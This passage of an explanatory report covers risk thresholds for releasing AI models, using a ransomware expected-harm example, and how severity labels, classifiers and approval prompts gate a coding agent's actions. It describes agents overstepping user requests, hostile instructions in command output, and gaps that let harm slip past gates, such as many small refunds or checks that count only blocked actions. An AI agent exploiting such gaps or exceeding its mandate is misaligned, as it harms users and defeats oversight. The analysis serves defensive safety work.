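CISA's table avoids this, even though it contains no probabilities. Exposure, automation and KEV listing all make an attack more likely, while total impact makes it more harmful. If an attack is very unlikely, greater harm may not justify acting. Suppose p is 0.001% and C_miss rises from 999 to 9,999. The cutoff falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is still far above p. Consistent with this, total impact does not shorten the table's deadline for an unlisted flaw if attackers can neither reach it nor automate an attack on it.

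### Limits on acceptable risk

An AI developer could use the same formula to decide when a model needs safeguards, but the result depends on whose losses it counts. In the earlier example, precautions cost $100 million and the harm would cost society $10 billion, so society's cutoff is a 1% chance of harm. If the company would bear only $200 million of that harm, its cutoff is 50%, because precautions cost half of what it would lose. Even a company that calculated honestly would therefore release models without safeguards at risks far above society's cutoff.

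A risk threshold can close this gap if someone other than the company sets it. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits could align companies' conduct with society's concerns, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define them. Other industries already have such limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Because these limits are a factor of 100 apart, a small error in an estimate is less likely to move a plant from acceptable to unacceptable, and regulators can judge the plants in between case by case.

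Setting the level requires value judgements that modelling cannot settle. Koessler and colleagues identify three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty. The benefits are especially hard to weigh for AI because a general-purpose model may help both attackers and defenders.

Companies can compare a risk threshold with an estimate of a model's risk just before release, or use it earlier to set a capability threshold. To set one, they would model how a capability leads to harm, find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards. US nuclear regulators have used risk thresholds in a similar way to choose safety measures.

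Koessler and colleagues prefer this indirect use for now, but even here they want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, not determine them.

### A model of expected harm

Anterola and colleagues built a model of this kind in July 2026. For each route to harm, such as ransomware attacks on companies, they multiply three quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

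They calculate this with and without AI for each route and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets anyone use the model on the developer's computers. It is below 1 if only approved customers have access. It can exceed 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

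An attack usually has several phases that must all succeed, so its probability of success is also a product. But attackers may have more than one way in and need only one to work. If phishing works with probability a and exploiting a software flaw works with probability b, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

Suppose that without AI, criminals make 20,000 ransomware attempts a year. Phishing works 20% of the time and exploiting a flaw 10%, so they get in 28% of the time. Half of those who get in spread through the network, and half of those do serious damage, so 7% of all attempts succeed. At $1 million per success, the harm is $1.4 billion a year.

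Now suppose an AI model raises the number of attempts to 25,000, the success rate for exploiting a flaw to 30% and the chance of spreading to 60%. The overall success rate rises to 13.2%, and the harm to $3.3 billion. The model adds $1.9 billion a year if available through a public API. With invented release factors of 0.1 for approved customers and 3 for downloadable weights, it would add $190 million if limited to approved customers and $5.7 billion if its weights were downloadable. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the developer could offer the model to approved customers but not to the public. A capability threshold alone could not separate these two cases, because the model's abilities are the same in both.

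### How much the numbers can bear

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little of their cyber model rests on data. They describe all its parameter values, including success probabilities, numbers of attacks and release factors, as their own "priors for illustration". They consider the evidence strongest for the total harm from cyberattacks and weakest for the effect of release conditions, and the decision in the ransomware example depends on that effect.

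Even the strongest figure is rough, because it starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. A model that added $1 billion would raise the central estimate by 0.2%, too small a change to detect. The $1 billion limit in California's law is also an imperfect fit, because it refers to property damage from a single incident, while the $500 billion is a yearly total that includes spending on defence.

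The success rate is based on tests in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Small errors matter in a chain that long. If every step has to work and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.4% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time.

Errors in the main factors multiply as well. Suppose the number of attempts, the success rate, the harm per success and the release factor could each be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine. The $190 million for approved customers might then be anywhere from $21 million to $1.7 billion, so even that release might exceed the limit.

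Anterola and colleagues give no number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin. Their model only identifies which evidence is missing. For the automation of AI research, they propose measuring the usual rate of AI progress and setting the threshold at a clear break from that trend, rather than estimating harm.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Despite these gaps, risk estimates are more useful for setting a capability threshold than for approving a particular release. Anterola and colleagues intend their risk model for setting thresholds and state that it does not determine release decisions. A developer that estimates risk just before a release has an expensive product waiting and many assumptions it can adjust. Lowering each of four factors by 30%, which might look reasonable for any one of them, cuts the estimated harm to less than a quarter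 of its original value (0.7^4 = 0.24). The developer has less room to make such adjustments if outside experts and regulators settle the assumptions before anyone has tested the AI model.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of $1 billion in added harm a year for AI models on a public API, and a risk model links that harm to scores on a cyber test. The best estimate of harm reaches the limit at a score of 60%, but the upper end of the range reaches it at 45%. The regulator still has to choose between the two scores, and the cost formula favours 45% if a miss would cost much more than unnecessary safeguards. Staff who test a new AI model then only have to measure its score, which is still hard, and don't have to estimate the number of criminals in the world each time.

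This method also helps people see where they disagree. Someone who thinks 45% is too strict has to argue that attackers would make fewer attempts, succeed less often or do less damage, and others can look for evidence on that point. Under the current wording, two experts can argue about whether a harm is "severe" without finding out which fact they disagree about.

The threshold would have to depend on how the developer releases the model, just as CISA's deadlines depend on whether a server is exposed. In this example, the threshold would be lowest for downloadable weights, higher for a public API and highest for access limited to approved customers. Each threshold would also need an expiry date, because the number of attackers, their other tools and the strength of defences all change.

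Cyber risk is the best place to try this, since attacks are common enough for researchers to check some of the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing their own guesses with structured expert estimates, incident records, more realistic attack tests and audits of how well safeguards work. Nobody knows enough about biological weapons risk to justify a precise limit, so developers still have to set those capability thresholds by expert judgement. They could at least use a list of the missing evidence to decide which studies to fund.

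## Severity labels as gates on an autonomous agent's actions

An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, too many for anyone to estimate the expected harm of each, so developers use quick severity ratings as gates. An agent that repairs software may use a flaw's score to decide whether to patch it now or later. A permission system rates the agent's own actions, such as deleting a file, before they happen, and blocks risky ones or asks a person about them.

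### Agents that patch by score

*AgenticVM* (2026) describes a research prototype that divides vulnerability management among several agents. An assessment agent uses fixed rules to check whether a reported flaw affects the organisation's own software. If the flaw has no CVSS score yet, a prediction agent uses a small language model to fill in the eight version 3.1 base metrics from the flaw's description. If the model's confidence in an answer is low, the system can send the case to a person.

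Confidence is a weak safeguard because a model can be confident in an answer that other raters would dispute. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites CVE-2023-29578, which scores 8.8 in the NVD and 5.5 in the database of Snyk, a security company. An agent told to patch everything that scores 7.0 or higher would patch this flaw immediately or defer it, depending on which database it used. If it checked both, it could ask a person about flaws whose scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and handle the rest alone.

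An agent that patches flaws automatically must still choose which to fix first because, as Martinuz and Ceravolo point out, analysing, testing and reviewing automated patches takes resources. Thousands of flaws are tied at a severity score of 9.8, so the score gives an agent with a long queue little basis for choosing among them.

### How Claude Code gates its actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used "auto mode" since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, an AI classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers, which work like coarse severity labels.

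| Tier | Typical actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions the user has allowed in advance | The action runs |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | The action runs, because the user can review the change through version control |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks the action |

The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before the final decision. More than twenty default rules list what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside the company and disabling logs. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back manual approval.

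### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate label produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a label catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones (0.05 × 9,990), so only 1.8% of its warnings would be correct. At 30 seconds per warning, a reviewer would spend more than four hours a day on them.

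The table shows how the result changes with the label's accuracy. The last two rows use the same 10,000 actions with error rates that Anthropic measured for its classifier.

| Gate | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
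| Claude Code, fast check only (93.4% and 8.5%) | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, both checks (83% and 0.4%) | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

Catching every harmful action would barely make the warnings more likely to be correct, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make them more than four times as likely to be correct. Anthropic's slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through an additional one in ten harmful actions. The 83% comes from only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%.

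Exempting safe actions from checks also reduces false alarms. If 8,000 of the 10,000 actions were file reads and project edits that ran without a check, the 5% label would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 500. This works only if the exempt actions are safe. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that reading a file can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code.

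Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. By the formula in the previous section, stopping a flagged action is worthwhile if a miss would do more than about 56 times as much harm as a needless stop. This assumes that the stop prevents the harm, which it may not if a person makes the final decision.

### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier figure was 93%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer who saw every action in the example above would approve 99.9% of them.

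A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

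Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own company's data might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

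If reviewers in the earlier example were no more alert than these testers, they would stop about one of the nine harmful actions the label flagged. They would then stop only about 12% of all harmful actions, even though the label flags 90% of them.

Other studies suggest approval prompts get little attention. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, so knowing about the danger was apparently not enough to make them review actions closely.

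Poor prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

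Asking people to write rules in advance may not help either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than per-action approval or review by a model. Drawing on their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A permission system that relaxes its labels after repeated approvals could therefore become less strict as its users tire.

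### What a label for one action leaves out

For a study of real sessions, Anthropic had a model grade harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file is a 0 and deleting rows from a production database is a 7. The same delete command might do no lasting harm on a test database, so a label based only on the command's text must be wrong for one of the two databases. An agent can also misjudge the harm by treating a shared system as a private test copy.

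Whether anyone can undo an action also depends on the situation. The command "git reset --hard" discards changes that a developer has not yet saved to the project's history. If there are no such changes, it is harmless, but otherwise it could destroy a day's work. Auto mode now checks for unsaved changes before it allows such a command. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine or a leak.

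A correct severity rating does not settle whether the user wanted the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented, so a more accurate harm score would not have prevented the error. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

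The miss rate may be much higher than 17% when requests are ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich, who varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The researchers designed these cases to be difficult, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that ambiguous requests are a weakness.

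Harm can also build up from actions that are each minor. If a company keeps three copies of a database, deleting one does little damage because two remain, so a label based on each deletion alone would allow all three. A label based on how many copies are left would catch the last deletion. But if a customer-service agent may grant refunds below $100 without approval, it could grant 200 refunds of $50, for a total of $10,000. No refund would look more suspicious than the others, so only a limit on the running total would stop them.

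Small risks also add up over many actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions has a 63% chance of causing it at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). An agent can therefore pose a high risk over a day even if every action is labeled "Low".

Claude Code's classifier can partly address this because it receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier commands. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. But the limits of 3 and 20 count only blocked actions, so a long series of allowed actions never triggers them.

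### OWASP's score for agent systems

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds some of the missing context to a score. It rates flaws in agent systems, such as an agent keeping administrator credentials from an earlier session, rather than individual actions. OWASP announced the current version, 0.8, in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, 2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but the security vendor Spektion still listed version 0.8 in mid-2026.

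A rater starts with the flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score, then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include whether it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can change its own instructions. OWASP combines the answers as follows:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
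- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw scores 2.1 (Low) on CVSS. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives an AIVSS score of 7.1 (High). OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases because its freedom to act creates most of the risk.

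The formula makes high scores easy to reach. With the same factors and no mitigation, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated High or Critical. All ten of OWASP's worked examples get one of those ratings, although CVSS rates four of them Medium or Low. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but a gate that stopped everything rated High or above would stop all ten.

The mitigation factor has the opposite effect. It is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Since the score before mitigation cannot exceed 10, a flaw with strong mitigations scores at most 6.7, which is Medium. A rater can therefore keep any flaw below High by rating its mitigations as strong, and that rater may work for the company that wants to release the agent. OWASP requires evidence that strong mitigations work, and it calls 0.67 provisional and in need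 of calibration. It also recommends that a committee use the score alongside its own judgement to decide how much review an agent needs before release.

The eight-rater test of AIVSS described earlier used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor total. One threat in *Beyond the Mandate*, with a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, scored 7.2. The version 0.8 formula would score the same threat 9.4, moving it from High to Critical, so the raters' close agreement is weak evidence about today's bands.

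Even for version 0.5, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. For a gate, agreement about the cutoff matters more than general agreement. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model that uses language models to rate agents, separately reports how often the raters agree that an agent falls below the gate's cutoff. Anyone who uses AIVSS as a gate could do the same.

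### Who assigns the label

If an agent rates its own actions, one mistake can lead it both to choose a harmful action and to give that action a rating that passes the gate. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy will choose the wrong command and rate it harmless. A separate rater helps only if it has different information or is less likely to make the same mistake.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier evaluates an action, so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received both was worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. Without those results, however, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. The classifier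 is also one of Anthropic's own models, so it may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

Payments raise the same problem. According to *Beyond the Mandate*, the shopping agent in Google's reference software for agent payments supplies risk data that other parties use to decide whether a purchase needs an extra identity check. The paper recommends that they accept this data only if an authorised source has signed it. If AgenticVM's predicted CVSS metrics determine what the system patches, they need a similar outside check.

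Users can weaken a gate too. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and many users have rules that allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

### Where labels work well

Reviewing 10,000 actions at ten seconds each would take a person almost 28 hours, so some automatic sorting is unavoidable. Automatic labeling takes a fraction of that time and isn't subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. A written rule is also easy to inspect and enforce, because an administrator can apply it to every employee's agent and an auditor can check whether the system followed it.

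Strict labels are acceptable when a false alarm does little harm. A coding agent that is wrongly blocked usually finds another way after one retry, but wrongly delaying a security patch may leave a system exposed.

Labels are most reliable for actions whose harm depends little on context. Searching for a word in the project's source code is almost always safe, and publishing a password is almost always harmful. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Deletions, uploads and changes to live systems are harder to label in advance. A gate for these actions should also depend on the target, whether anyone can undo the action and what the agent has already done, much as CISA's 2026 directive factors in exposure as well as impact.

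Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reviewers need better information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line. Reviewers would be more likely to catch dangerous commands if the prompt named the system, listed what the command would change and stated whether a backup exists.
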